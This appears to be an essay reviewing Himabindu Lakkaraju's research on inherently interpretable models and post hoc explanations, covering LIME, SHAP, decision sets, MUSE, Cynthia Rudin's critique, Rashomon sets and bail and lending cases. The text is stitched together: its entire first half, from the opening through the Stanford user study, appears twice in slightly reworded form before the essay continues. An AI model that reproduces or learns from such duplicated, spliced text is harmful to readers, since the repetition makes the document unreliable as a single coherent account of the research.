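# Himabindu Lakkaraju on post hoc explanations and inherently interpretable models

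## From building readable models to explaining black boxes, 2016 to 2019

Himabindu Lakkaraju is an assistant professor at Harvard University, with appointments in the Business School and the Department of Computer Science. She studies machine learning for decisions such as bail, medical treatment and credit, where a judge, doctor or loan officer has to work out how much to rely on a model's prediction. To help that person understand the model, an engineer can build one simple enough to read, or keep a complicated model and use a separate method to describe what it does. Lakkaraju has worked on both approaches and has tested how far the descriptions can be trusted.

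Researchers disagree about when each approach is acceptable. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and an early co-author of Lakkaraju's, argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for readable models rather than explanations of unreadable ones. Lakkaraju's position is harder to determine because it is spread across ten years of papers, most of them joint work, whose subject moved from if-then rules to language models. Her view may have changed with the subject or stayed the same.

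### One loan decision, two approaches

Suppose a bank refuses a loan and the applicant asks why. The bank may be using an inherently interpretable model, which is designed so that people can see how it reaches a prediction by reading the model itself. The model might be a page of rules, one of which predicts default for anyone with two or more missed payments. The loan officer could then find the rule that applied and read it to the applicant.

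The bank may instead be using a black box, a model whose workings people cannot follow because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. The officer can then run an explanation method, a procedure that analyses the trained model from outside and produces a post hoc explanation of its behaviour. This is often a feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed. It might show that missed payments counted heavily against the applicant and income slightly in favour. In the teaching slides *Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, Lakkaraju labels the two approaches "Take 1" and "Take 2", and says any explanation must be faithful and understandable to a user.

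Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. The page of rules is completely faithful, since the rule that the officer reads out is the rule that refused the loan. A post hoc explanation nearly always differs from the model to some degree. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) conceded that an explanation can seldom be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model, and nobody can read a complete description of a black box.

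Their explanation method, LIME, therefore aims at something smaller. It tries to be faithful only in the neighbourhood of one case. For the refused applicant it works like this:

1. Sample points near the application, by making up many variants of it with some details changed.
2. Ask the black box for its prediction on each variant.
3. Weight the variants by their distance from the real application, so that close copies count most.
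4. Fit a simple linear model to the weighted predictions, using only a few features.
5. Read off the weights of the linear model as the explanation.

In the fourth step LIME looks for the linear model *g* with the smallest value of Σ π(*z*)(*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))², where *f*(*z*) is the black box's output on variant *z* and π(*z*) is that variant's closeness to the real case. Nothing in the procedure requires a look inside *f*, so it works on a secret model as well as on a merely complicated one. It is also cheap for small models: with 5,000 samples, Ribeiro and his co-authors explained a prediction by a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop. They were open about a weakness. If the black box behaves in a strongly non-linear way even close to the applicant, there may be no faithful linear explanation to find. (Later tests, some of them by Lakkaraju and her co-authors,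 turned up more serious trouble.)

A year later, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP scores each feature by how much the expected prediction changes once the feature's value is known, averaged over every order in which the features could be added. The scores add up exactly to the difference between the model's average prediction and its prediction for this applicant.

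### Decision sets

Lakkaraju began with readable models. *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016) presented a classifier made of separate if-then rules. One rule, learned from medical records, predicts lung cancer for a patient who has a respiratory illness, smokes and is at least 50. The paper appeared at the same August 2016 conference as LIME.

Each rule in a decision set stands alone, with no "else" linking it to the others, so the order of the rules does not matter. A decision list, an older kind of readable model, chains its rules: if this, then depression; else if that, then diabetes. A short rule low in the list looks simple, but it applies only to patients who fit none of the earlier rules, so the reader has to keep all of those rules in mind. The drawback of a decision set is that a patient can fit no rule, or two rules that contradict each other. The model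 then falls back on a default label, or on the rule with the better record in training. In the experiments, these fallbacks decided between 14% and 22% of cases.

To learn a decision set, the method first collects every combination of conditions that holds for at least 1% of the records. Each combination can serve as the if-part of a rule. It then chooses the set of rules *R* that makes a weighted sum of seven terms, λ₁*f*₁(*R*) + … + λ₇*f*₇(*R*), as large as possible. Lakkaraju's slides sort the terms under five criteria:

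- Precision: a penalty for each person who fits a rule but belongs to a different class from the one the rule predicts.
- Recall: a reward for each person whom at least one rule labels correctly.
- Distinctness: a penalty for each person who fits two rules at once, with one term for pairs of rules that predict the same class and another for pairs that disagree.
- Parsimony: one penalty for the number of rules and one for the number of conditions in them.
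- Class coverage: a reward for each class that has a rule of its own, which keeps rare diseases from dropping out.

A small case shows how these pull against each other. Imagine a bank with records of ten past borrowers, six who repaid and four who defaulted, and two rules:

*If Income ≥ 40,000 and Employed = Yes then Repays*

*If Missed-Payments ≥ 2 then Defaults*

Suppose the Repays rule fits five borrowers who repaid and one well-paid borrower who defaulted. The Defaults rule fits three defaulters, including the well-paid one whom the Repays rule mislabels. That makes one precision error, one overlap between rules for different classes, and eight borrowers whom at least one rule labels correctly. Two borrowers fit neither rule. The set has two rules, three conditions, and a rule for each class.

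Adding *Missed-Payments ≤ 1* to the Repays rule excludes the well-paid defaulter. This removes both the precision error and the overlap and keeps recall at eight, but it adds one more condition to read. The method accepts the change if the weights on precision and on that kind of overlap together exceed the weight on conditions. Interpretability is therefore defined by numbers that someone must choose. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec chose the weights by searching for the best predictions on 5% of the data, subject to limits they had fixed themselves, including at most 15 rules and an average of at most 10 conditions per rule.

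Finding the best set exactly is NP-hard, meaning that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. But the objective is submodular, which means that a new rule adds no more to a large set than to a smaller set inside it. This allows a method called smooth local search, which starts with no rules and uses random sampling to estimate how much each candidate would raise or lower the score. It adds rules that clearly help and removes rules that clearly hurt, one at a time, until no such change remains. It then draws the final set at random, with odds that depend on which rules it kept. The better result of two runs with different settings has an expected score of at least about 2/5 of the best possible.

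This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the objective subtracts each penalty from a large constant to keep every term positive, and those constants count towards the score. In the bank example, with four candidate if-parts of up to three conditions each and all weights equal to one, no decision set could score more than 388, and a set with no rules scores 376. The case for decision sets therefore has to rest on their experimental results. Learning them was also slow. In *PyIDS*, Filip and Kliegr call the original method relatively computationally intensive and present a version that is up to several orders of magnitude faster.

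### What the rules cost and what readers gained

The experiments covered about 86,000 defendants released on bail, 21,000 school students and 150,000 patients. Decision sets had AUC scores of 69.8, 75.1 and 61.2 on the three problems, where 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect. Random forests, which combine too many decision trees for anyone to read as a whole, scored 70.9, 77.1 and 63.9. Bayesian decision lists, the closest readable alternative, scored lower than decision sets on all three.

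The readable model lost a little accuracy, which the paper's introduction treats as normal, calling interpretability and accuracy "generally two competing objectives". Other researchers dispute this accuracy–interpretability trade-off for many problems, and one of the paper's own experiments complicates it. When Lakkaraju and colleagues removed the parsimony terms, AUC on the medical data rose from 61.2 to 63.6, almost level with the random forest. The model was still a set of rules, though more tiresome to read, with 14 rules instead of 12 and an average of about seven conditions per rule instead of about three. Nearly all of the accuracy loss on that data set therefore came from insisting on short rules.

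The more unusual part of the paper is its user study. Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec held that people should be able to tell from a model's rules where one class ends and another begins. This was a harder standard than that of many researchers at the time, who called any rule-based model interpretable because a person could in principle parse it. They tested it on 47 students from a data mining course at Stanford, showing each student either a decision set or a Bayesian decision list learned from the medical data. Students answered ten true-or-false questions, such as whether they could be absolutely sure that a patient with a respiratory illness who smokes has lung cancer. (Under the rule above they could not, because the age is missing.) Two more questions asked them to describe in plain language the patients with a particular disease. Two evaluators marked the descriptions independently,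 and the researchers excluded the roughly one in ten on which the evaluators disagreed.

| | Decision set | Bayesian decision list |
|---|---|---|
| Share correct, true-or-false questions | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Average time per question | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Share correct, written descriptions | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| Average time per correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |

The gap on descriptions is very large, and the errors fit the explanation. Students with the decision list tended to forget that each rule applies only when the earlier ones don't. Some wrote that a patient without lung cancer probably had depression.

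Still, the study does not show that people in general understand decision sets. The students already knew about logical conjunctions and if-then-else structures, and a judge may not. The study also compares only two ways of writing rules, both of them inherently interpretable. No group worked from a black box with a post hoc explanation, so the study cannot settle which approach serves a decision maker better. I think it does show convincingly, for readers like these students, that a model made entirely of rules can still mislead the people who read it.

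## From building readable models to explaining black boxes, 2016 to 2019

Himabindu Lakkaraju is an assistant professor at Harvard University, with appointments in the Business School and the Department of Computer Science. She studies machine learning for decisions such as bail, medical treatment and credit, where a judge, doctor or loan officer must decide how much to rely on a model's prediction. To help that person understand the model, an engineer can either build one simple enough for people to read or keep a complicated one and use a separate method to describe what it does. Lakkaraju has worked on both approaches and has tested how much trust the descriptions deserve.

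Researchers disagree about when each approach is acceptable. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University and an early co-author of Lakkaraju's, argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions call for readable models rather than explanations of unreadable ones. Lakkaraju's position is harder to determine because it is spread across ten years of papers, most of them joint work, whose subject moved from if-then rules to language models. Her view may have changed over that time, or only the models may have.

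### One loan decision, two approaches

Suppose a bank refuses a loan and the applicant asks why. If the bank uses an inherently interpretable model, which is designed so that people can see how it makes predictions by reading the model itself, the loan officer can find the answer there. The model might be a page of rules, one of which predicts default for anyone with two or more missed payments. The officer finds the rule that applied and reads it to the applicant.

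Or the bank may be using a black box, a model whose workings people cannot follow because it is too complex or because its owner keeps it secret. The officer cannot read this model but can run an explanation method, a procedure that analyses the model after training and produces a post hoc explanation of its behaviour. This is often a feature attribution, which scores how much each input contributed. It might show that missed payments counted heavily against the applicant and income slightly in favour. In *Interpreting Machine Learning Models*, a set of teaching slides, Lakkaraju labels the two approaches "Take 1" and "Take 2", and requires any explanation to be faithful and understandable to a user.

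Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does. The page of rules is completely faithful because the rule that the officer reads out is the rule that refused the loan. A post hoc explanation nearly always differs from the model in some way. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) conceded in *Why Should I Trust You?* that an explanation can seldom be completely faithful unless it is a complete description of the model, and nobody can read a complete description of a black box.

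Their explanation method, LIME, therefore aims at something smaller. It tries to be faithful only in the neighbourhood of one case. For the refused applicant it works like this:

1. Sample points near the application, by making up many variants that differ from it in some details.
2. Ask the black box for its prediction on each variant.
3. Weight the variants by their distance from the real application, so that close copies count most.
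4. Fit a simple linear model to the weighted predictions, using only a few features.
5. Read off the weights of the linear model as the explanation.

In the fourth step LIME looks for the linear model *g* with the smallest value of Σ π(*z*)(*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))², where *f*(*z*) is the black box's output on variant *z* and π(*z*) is that variant's closeness to the real case. Nothing in the procedure requires a look inside *f*, so it works on a secret model as well as on a merely complicated one. It is also cheap for small models: with 5,000 samples, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction by a forest of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop. They were open about a weakness. If the black box behaves in a strongly non-linear way even close to the applicant, there may be no faithful linear explanation to find. (Later tests, some of them by Lakkaraju and her co-authors,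 turned up more serious trouble.)

A year later, Lundberg and Lee (2017) introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. SHAP scores each feature by how much the expected prediction shifts when that feature's value is added, averaged over every possible order of the features. The scores add up exactly to the difference between the model's average prediction and its prediction for this applicant.

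### Decision sets

Lakkaraju began with readable models. *Interpretable Decision Sets* (Lakkaraju, Bach and Leskovec, 2016), presented at the same August 2016 conference as LIME, describes a classifier made of separate if-then rules. One rule it learned from medical records predicts lung cancer for a patient who has a respiratory illness, smokes and is at least 50.

Each rule in a decision set stands alone, and the order of the rules doesn't matter. An older kind of readable model, the decision list, chains its rules with "else": if this, then depression; else if that, then diabetes. Even a short rule low in the list applies only to patients whom no earlier rule covered, so the reader has to keep all the earlier conditions in mind. In a decision set, however, a patient can fit no rule, or two rules that contradict each other. The model then falls back on a default label, or on the rule that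 performed better in training. In the experiments, these fallbacks decided between 14% and 22% of cases.

To learn a decision set, the method first collects every combination of conditions that holds for at least 1% of the records. Each combination can serve as the if-part of a rule. It then looks for the set of rules *R* that makes a weighted sum of seven terms, λ₁*f*₁(*R*) + … + λ₇*f*₇(*R*), as large as possible. In her slides Lakkaraju sorts the terms under five criteria:

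- Precision: a penalty for each person who fits a rule but belongs to a different class from the one the rule predicts.
- Recall: a reward for each person whom at least one rule labels correctly.
- Distinctness: a penalty for each person who fits two rules at once, with one term for pairs of rules that predict the same class and another for pairs that disagree.
- Parsimony: one penalty for the number of rules and one for the number of conditions in them.
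- Class coverage: a reward for each class that has a rule of its own, which keeps rare diseases from dropping out.

A small case shows how these pull against each other. Imagine a bank with records of ten past borrowers, six who repaid and four who defaulted, and two rules:

*If Income ≥ 40,000 and Employed = Yes then Repays*

*If Missed-Payments ≥ 2 then Defaults*

Suppose the Repays rule fits five borrowers who repaid and one who defaulted. The Defaults rule fits three borrowers, all defaulters, including the well-paid one whom the Repays rule got wrong. That makes one precision error, one overlap between rules that disagree, and eight borrowers whom at least one rule labels correctly. Two borrowers fit neither rule. The set has two rules, one for each class, with three conditions in total.

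Adding *Missed-Payments ≤ 1* to the Repays rule excludes the well-paid defaulter, which removes both the precision error and the overlap and leaves recall at eight. It also gives the reader one more condition to read. The change raises the score if the weights on precision and on that kind of overlap together exceed the weight on conditions. This measure of interpretability therefore depends on numbers that somebody must choose. Lakkaraju and colleagues chose theirs by searching for the best predictions on 5% of the data, subject to limits they had set themselves, including at most 15 rules and an average of at most 10 conditions per rule.

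Finding the best set of rules exactly is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. But the objective is submodular, meaning that a new rule adds no more to a large set than it would to a smaller set inside it, so a method called smooth local search can be used. The search starts with no rules and uses random sampling to estimate how much each candidate would raise or lower the score. It adds rules that clearly help and removes rules that clearly hurt, one at a time, until no such changes remain. It then outputs a randomly drawn set that is more likely to include the rules it kept. The search is run twice with different settings, and the better result has an expected score of at least about 2/5 of the best possible.

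This guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because the objective subtracts each penalty from a large constant to keep every term positive, and these constants count towards the score. In the bank example, with four candidate if-parts of up to three conditions each and all weights equal to one, no decision set could score more than 388, and a set with no rules scores 376. The case for decision sets therefore has to rest on their experimental results. The original learning method was also slow. In *PyIDS*, Filip and Kliegr call it relatively computationally intensive, and they wrote a version up to several orders of magnitude faster.

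### What the rules cost and what readers gained

The experiments covered about 86,000 defendants out on bail, 21,000 school students and 150,000 patients. On AUC, a measure on which 50 is guessing and 100 is perfect, decision sets scored 69.8, 75.1 and 61.2 respectively. Random forests, which combine many decision trees and which nobody can read as a whole, scored 70.9, 77.1 and 63.9. Bayesian decision lists, the closest readable rival, scored lower than decision sets on all three.

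The readable model lost a little accuracy, and Lakkaraju and colleagues treat such a loss as normal in the paper's introduction, where they call interpretability and accuracy "generally two competing objectives". Other researchers dispute this accuracy–interpretability trade-off for many problems, and one of the paper's own experiments complicates it. When Lakkaraju and colleagues removed the parsimony terms, AUC on the medical data rose from 61.2 to 63.6, almost level with the random forest. The average rule grew from about three conditions to about seven, and the set from 12 rules to 14. The model was more tiresome to read but still consisted of rules, so nearly all of the accuracy loss on that data set came from insisting on short rules.

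The more unusual part of the paper is its user study. Earlier work had often called any rule-based model interpretable because a person could in principle parse it. The 2016 paper sets a harder standard, that people should be able to tell from the rules where one class ends and another begins. The researchers tested this on 47 students from a data mining course at Stanford. Each student saw only one model from the medical data, either a decision set or a Bayesian decision list. Ten questions were true-or-false, such as whether you can be absolutely sure that a patient with a respiratory illness who smokes has lung cancer. Under the rule above, the answer is no because the patient's age is missing. Two more questions asked for a plain-language description of the patients with a particular disease. Two evaluators marked the descriptions independently, and the analysis left out the roughly one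 in ten on which they disagreed.

| | Decision set | Bayesian decision list |
|---|---|---|
| Share correct, true-or-false questions | 0.97 | 0.82 |
| Average time per true-or-false question | 28 seconds | 36 seconds |
| Share correct, written descriptions | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| Average time per correct description | 113 seconds | 397 seconds |

The gap on descriptions is very large, and it seems to have arisen because students with the decision list tended to forget that a rule applies only when the earlier rules don't. Some wrote that a patient without lung cancer probably had depression.

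However, the students already knew about conjunctions and if-then-else structures, which a judge may not, so the result may not hold for everyone who would use a decision set. Both groups also read an inherently interpretable model, and neither worked from a black box with a post hoc explanation, so the study doesn't show which approach serves a decision maker better. It is good evidence that a model made entirely of rules can still mislead its readers.

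Lakkaraju and Rudin (2017) presented Lakkaraju's next readable model in *Learning Cost-Effective and Interpretable Treatment Regimes*. They learned rules for choosing treatments for asthma patients and for deciding bail. Their objective rewards good expected outcomes and subtracts the cost of the treatment and the cost of gathering the information the rules need, since a lung test costs more than asking someone's age. The rules form a decision list, which suits this task better than the one the Stanford students had struggled with, because a doctor with one patient can start at the top, order tests as the rules call for them, and stop at the first rule that fits, without having to describe a whole class of patients. In the 2016 preprint, *Learning Cost-Effective Treatment Regimes Using Markov Decision Processes*, Lakkaraju and Rudin argued that such models must be interpretable if decision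 makers are to have any reasonable chance of using them. This argument is about adoption, and it leaves open whether a good enough explanation of a black box would do as well.

### Decision sets as explanations

By then Lakkaraju was already trying to explain black boxes. *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models* (2017), which she wrote with Ece Kamar, Rich Caruana and Jure Leskovec, used decision sets to approximate models that people could not read. The same four developed the idea in *Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (2019). The 2017 paper gives the growing complexity of models as the reason such tools are needed, and the 2019 paper adds that many models are proprietary.

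The 2019 method, MUSE, takes a data set and the labels that a black box assigns to it, and learns rules that reproduce those labels. The rules have two levels. An outer condition picks out a subgroup, such as self-employed applicants, and inner rules describe how the black box treats people within it. A user can choose the features that define the subgroups, so a doctor who cares about smoking and exercise gets an explanation that divides patients along those lines. Much of the objective carries over from 2016:

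| Criterion | Decision set as a classifier, 2016 | Decision set as an explanation, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | Penalty where a rule's label differs from the true label | Penalty where a rule's label differs from the black box's label |
| Recall | Reward for each person whom some rule labels correctly | Reward for each person who fits some rule, whatever the label |
| Distinctness | Two penalties for people who fit two rules | One such penalty, plus one for features that appear in both the outer and inner conditions |
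| Parsimony | Penalties for rules and for conditions | Penalty for conditions; fixed limits on the number of rules, their width and the number of subgroups |
| Class coverage | Reward for each class with a rule | No term |

The first row is the one that matters. In 2016 a rule made an error on a person if *y* ≠ *c*, where *y* is what really happened and *c* is the rule's label. In 2019 it makes an error if *B*(*x*) ≠ *c*, where *B*(*x*) is the black box's prediction. The paper calls this count "disagreement". So little else separates the two tasks that the researchers could take the 2016 method, train it on a black box's labels and use it as a rival to MUSE. (The worst-case guarantee for the search does drop, from 2/5 to about 1/5.)

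In the earlier example of ten borrowers, the improved pair of rules correctly labels all eight borrowers it covers. But suppose the bank decides with a neural network, and the network predicts that one of the five good borrowers under the Repays rule will default. The decision set is right about that borrower and the network is wrong, which makes the decision set a wrong explanation of the network. The bank will refuse the borrower and give a rule under which the loan should have been approved. The rules are just as easy to read as before, but because the network now makes the decision, somebody has to check them against it.

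Lakkaraju and colleagues measured how closely the explanation matched the black box by counting the share of people to whom both gave the same label. For a five-layer neural network that predicts depression, MUSE reached about 80% agreement with an average of 10 conditions per rule, while competing methods needed at least 20 to do the same. This is a clear improvement, but the explanation still gives a different label from the network for about one person in five.

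An explanation can also match a network's labels without showing what the network relies on. Suppose the bank's network ignores missed payments and uses postcodes instead, and the borrowers with missed payments all happen to live in the same few postcodes. Rules about missed payments could then have zero disagreement with the network. If an applicant cleared their arrears because of that explanation, the bank would refuse them again.

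The 2019 user studies do not close this gap, because they measured how well people read the explanation. Thirty-three participants answered five questions each about how the depression model would treat particular patients. They got 94.5% right with MUSE, 89.2% with the 2016 decision sets and 83.7% with Bayesian decision lists. Another 11 people, who saw explanations tailored to each question, got 98.3% right in about half the time. An answer counted as right if it followed from the rules on the screen, so a participant could score 100% and still be wrong about the network wherever its predictions differed from the rules. The paper also gives no accuracy figure for the network, or for a decision set trained on the diagnoses themselves, so a reader cannot tell whether the network was needed.

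## Rudin's objection and Lakkaraju's conditional rule, 2018 to 2022

In 2019 Lakkaraju and her co-authors took the black box as given and worked on describing it. Rudin asked why anyone should use one to decide on bail or medical treatment in the first place. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, a paper that Lakkaraju and others cite as a 2019 work, makes an argument that runs like this:

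1. If an explanation matched the black box everywhere, people could use the explanation and discard the black box.
2. If it does not match everywhere, it is wrong about some cases, and nobody knows which.
3. On structured data, meaning tables of meaningful features such as age, income and past arrests, readable models often predict about as well as black boxes.
4. High-stakes decisions should therefore rest on readable models.

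The claim that a perfect explanation would replace the black box is a strong objection to descriptions of a whole model, such as the rules MUSE produces, but a weaker one to LIME. A LIME explanation could be perfectly faithful near one applicant and still be useless as a replacement, because it gives no predictions for applicants who are not similar to that one.

Rudin's case against LIME depends on the claim that explanations go wrong without anyone knowing where. Her example is an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time. Because it is wrong the other 10% of the time, she concludes that people can trust neither the explanation nor the model. This seems too quick, because a loan officer who has both a MUSE rule and the black box's prediction can see whether the two labels differ, and can ignore the rule if they do. The officer cannot tell, however, whether a rule gives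 the right label for the wrong reason, and Rudin treats this as the more important problem.

She illustrates it with COMPAS, a commercial risk score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions and whose owner keeps the formula secret. In 2016 journalists at ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race had weight in the model even when age and criminal history were included, and accused COMPAS of racial bias. But age and criminal history are correlated with race in the data, and COMPAS seems to be non-linear, so a linear model may put weight on race only because it cannot fit the non-linear patterns. Rudin showed that ProPublica's model could not settle whether COMPAS depends on race, but she did not show that COMPAS ignores it.

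Some of Rudin's other objections concern the black box itself. People enter more than 130 inputs into COMPAS by hand. If 1% of entries are wrong, independently, about 73% of forms contain at least one mistake. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness of the current charge, which the judge is supposed to weigh separately, and Rudin suspects that many judges do not know this. These are good reasons to prefer a short, published model, and they would hold even if explanation methods were perfect.

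### Does a readable model predict as well?

The choice then depends on accuracy, because a hospital might reasonably accept an imperfect explanation if an interpretable model would produce more wrong diagnoses. Rudin calls it a myth that a model must be less accurate to be interpretable. Her best-known evidence is a three-rule list that predicts arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for people aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. On data from Broward County, Florida, the list was about as accurate as COMPAS.

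An algorithm called CORELS produced the list. It minimises the list's error rate on the training cases plus λ times the number of rules. With λ = 0.01, an extra rule has to cut the error rate by at least one percentage point to be included. CORELS found the provably best list for this data set in under a minute, whereas the search for decision sets guarantees only a fraction of the best score.

COMPAS is a black box because it is secret, and Rudin notes that its documentation suggests people could understand it if the owner published it. The comparison therefore shows that a court has little reason to buy a secret score, but it is weak evidence that three rules can match a large neural network.

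Rudin's credit-scoring example is more relevant. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which it asked entrants to build a black box that predicts default and then explain it. Rudin's team instead entered a readable model that adds up a separate score for each feature, and won a prize. Rudin reports no difference in performance between the readable models and the explained black boxes. She had seen similar results in earlier work on New York's electrical grid, where algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed data set. The larger gains came from engineers who could read the model and point out mistakes in the data.

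Much of this evidence comes from Rudin's own projects, and others who favoured readable models made more moderate claims. @Scale's *Friends don't let friends deploy black-box models* (2018) summarises a talk by Rich Caruana, Lakkaraju's co-author on the 2017 and 2019 papers. Caruana said that developers often have to trade accuracy for intelligibility, but that additive models often make this trade-off unnecessary.

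### Many good models, some of them simple

Rudin also has a theoretical reason to expect readable models to do well. The statistician Leo Breiman had pointed out that many quite different models often fit the same data about equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after the Japanese film. The Rashomon set makes the idea exact. For a family of models *F* it contains every model *f* in *F* with

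*L*(*f*) ≤ *L*(*f*\*) + θ,

where *L* is the error rate on the data, *f*\* is the best model in the family and θ is the extra error that someone is willing to accept. If the best model is wrong about 20% of past borrowers and θ is 0.01, the set contains every model that is wrong about 21% or fewer.

Rudin argues that a large Rashomon set probably includes a model that people can read. Suppose that every complicated model has a simple one within some distance δ of it, in the way that a smooth curve can lie close to a wigglier one. If the Rashomon set contains an entire ball of radius δ around some complicated model, it also contains the nearby simple model, which is therefore accurate too. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which a large Rashomon set guarantees that such a model exists. The argument depends heavily on the assumption that simple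 models lie nearby, which may be false. Even if it is true, finding the simple model can be computationally hard, as Rudin admits.

The argument also needs a reason for the set to be large in the first place. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, a paper Rudin co-wrote, trace it to noise, meaning randomness in the outcome itself. Two borrowers with identical applications may fare differently because one of them loses a job. Their argument has four steps:

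1. Noise increases the variance of a model's errors.
2. With more variance, a model that looks good on its training data does worse on new data.
3. The analyst notices this in testing and switches to a simpler family, such as shallower decision trees.
4. In the simpler family a larger share of the models is nearly as good as the best, so an even simpler one may do.

Suppose, for example, that a complicated model is wrong about 10% of borrowers and a page of rules about 14%. If each borrower's recorded outcome is flipped with probability ρ = 0.2, an error rate of *e* becomes *e* + ρ(1 − 2*e*), so the two models now appear wrong about 26% and 28.4% of borrowers. The gap shrinks from 4 points to 2.4. The variance of a single right-or-wrong result is *e*(1 − *e*), which for the complicated model rises from 0.09 to about 0.19. In a test on 1,000 borrowers, the standard error of its score rises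 from 0.9 points to 1.4, which makes the smaller gap harder to detect.

Semenova and colleagues proved the first step for several kinds of noise. On 19 data sets, they also found that simpler families had larger Rashomon ratios (the share of a family that belongs to the Rashomon set). When they added noise to four real data sets, cross-validation chose shallower trees. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that when labels are noisy, an analyst has to simplify even if a complex process generated the data.

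However, noisy outcomes favour simple models most when data are limited, which is common in medicine and less so in consumer credit. In the example, the complicated model is still 2.4 points better, and a lender with a million records could measure that difference and profit from it. The bound that Semenova and colleagues use for the second step also tightens as the number of records grows.

Rudin (2025) sets another limit in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. The Rashomon effect may be weaker for problems where the label is not random, such as whether a photograph contains a chair. She accepts that very complex neural networks dominate vision and language, though in the 2018 paper she described readable networks that identify a bird by comparing its head or feathers with parts of training photographs. These had about the same accuracy as the black boxes they came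 from.

### The rule in the 2020 tutorial

Lakkaraju discussed Rudin's thesis in June 2020 on a TWIML podcast episode, *AI for High-Stakes Decision-Making with Hima Lakkaraju* (2020), but the published description lists the topic without giving her answer. She gave a written answer in *Explaining Machine Learning Predictions*, a tutorial she taught at that year's NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, with Julius Adebayo of MIT and Sameer Singh, one of LIME's inventors. On a slide that cites Rudin, their advice to anyone able to build an interpretable model that is "adequately accurate for your setting" was "DO IT!" In all other cases, they wrote, post hoc explanations "come to the rescue".

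Three people wrote the rule, but Lakkaraju repeated it word for word in course slides that carry only her name. The slides are undated, but their full-day timetable would fit the day-long Stanford workshop that Kim (2022) described in *ML Explainability*, on a blog that November.

The tutorial gives its reasons for the exception just before it states the rule. An accuracy–interpretability trade-off may exist "in certain settings", though the presenters add that in others people can build models that are both readable and accurate. Another slide supposes that a user has too little data to build a model from scratch, "And, all you have is a (proprietary) black box!" Both conditions matter, because a shortage of data does not by itself favour a black box, and by the noise argument it favours a simple model. It becomes a reason for the exception when somebody else has already trained a model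 on data that the user lacks. Lakkaraju's 2023 keynote slides, *Bringing Order to Chaos*, drop the shortage of data and list having only a proprietary black box as a separate reason.

Rudin also suggested a conditional rule, a regulatory mandate that, for certain high-stakes decisions, nobody may deploy a black box when an interpretable model with the same level of performance exists. Her rule is more lenient than the tutorial's on one point. Suppose a black box classifies 80% of borrowers correctly and a page of rules classifies 78% correctly. Rudin's mandate would let the bank keep the black box because it performs better. Under the tutorial's rule, the bank should use the page of rules if 78% is adequate for lending.

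Rudin's overall position is still the stricter one. She expects that more work on the data and the model would usually close those two points, and she wrote in 2018 that she had not yet found a high-stakes application that needed a complete black box. She also does not think a post hoc explanation solves the problem in the remaining cases.

### Four decisions under both views

In the course slides, Lakkaraju lists advertisements, products and suggested friends as applications where nobody needs to understand the model, because a wrong prediction has little or no consequence. The slides also exempt well-studied problems on which people have validated models extensively in real use. Understanding becomes critical when such validation is missing, when the data in use may differ from the training data, or when an important criterion such as safety is too hard to write down in full. Rudin's 2018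 argument was about high-stakes decisions. In *On Rashomon sets, the mathematics of simplicity*, an interview AIhub published in August 2026, she said black boxes are generally fine where people don't care much if things go wrong, and gave advertising as an example.

Outlining organs on a medical scan is a less obvious case for a black box, since a bad outline could harm a patient. Rudin told AIhub that a black box can do the job because a person can fix the result afterwards. Lakkaraju's view probably agrees with Rudin's here, as long as the clinician really does check the outline. In an undated interview, AI2050's *Community Perspective*, Lakkaraju said explanations are needed where a tool will sometimes be wrong and a person has to be able to override it. That condition covers a clinician correcting an outline, but her examples were diagnosis and lending. A loan officer has nothing to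 compare a predicted default with. A clinician can see that a line has missed the edge of the kidney and override the model without an explanation, so Lakkaraju's reason for requiring one mostly doesn't apply.

Both views favour a readable model for a bail risk score. The three-rule list did as well as COMPAS, so if COMPAS is accurate enough for the courts, the list is too. Lakkaraju's own results support a readable model slightly less strongly, because her 2016 decision set scored slightly below a random forest on bail data. A court following the tutorial would have to decide whether the lower score was adequate. Rudin would want the developers to try longer rules or better features.

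Rudin and Lakkaraju disagree more clearly about a bail model that is already in use. On a tutorial slide meant to show that understanding a model helps people detect bias, Lakkaraju and colleagues drew a defendant marked "Risky to Release" and an observer who learns that the prediction relies on race and gender. The slide cites the ProPublica team's 2016 analysis, which Rudin uses to show how an explanation can mislead. The example supports the tutorial's claim only if the explanation is faithful, and nobody outside the company could check that.

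The hardest of the four cases is the lender that uses a vendor's model. Suppose a small bank has few past borrowers and buys its scores from a company that will not reveal the formula. This case fits the tutorial's exception. The bank can run LIME on the vendor's model or use a counterfactual explanation, which finds a change to the application that would reverse the decision. In the tutorial's example, the applicant learns that a salary increase of 50,000 and three months of on-time credit card payments would get the loan approved.

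Rudin doubts that counterfactual explanations are enough. The method looks for the smallest change, but the smallest change may differ between applicants, and the bank's formula for distance doesn't account for their circumstances. Lakkaraju and colleagues themselves showed how such advice can fail. In their example, an applicant cuts a debt from $3,250 to $1,000 as instructed and returns a year later, but the advice no longer holds because the applicant is a year older.

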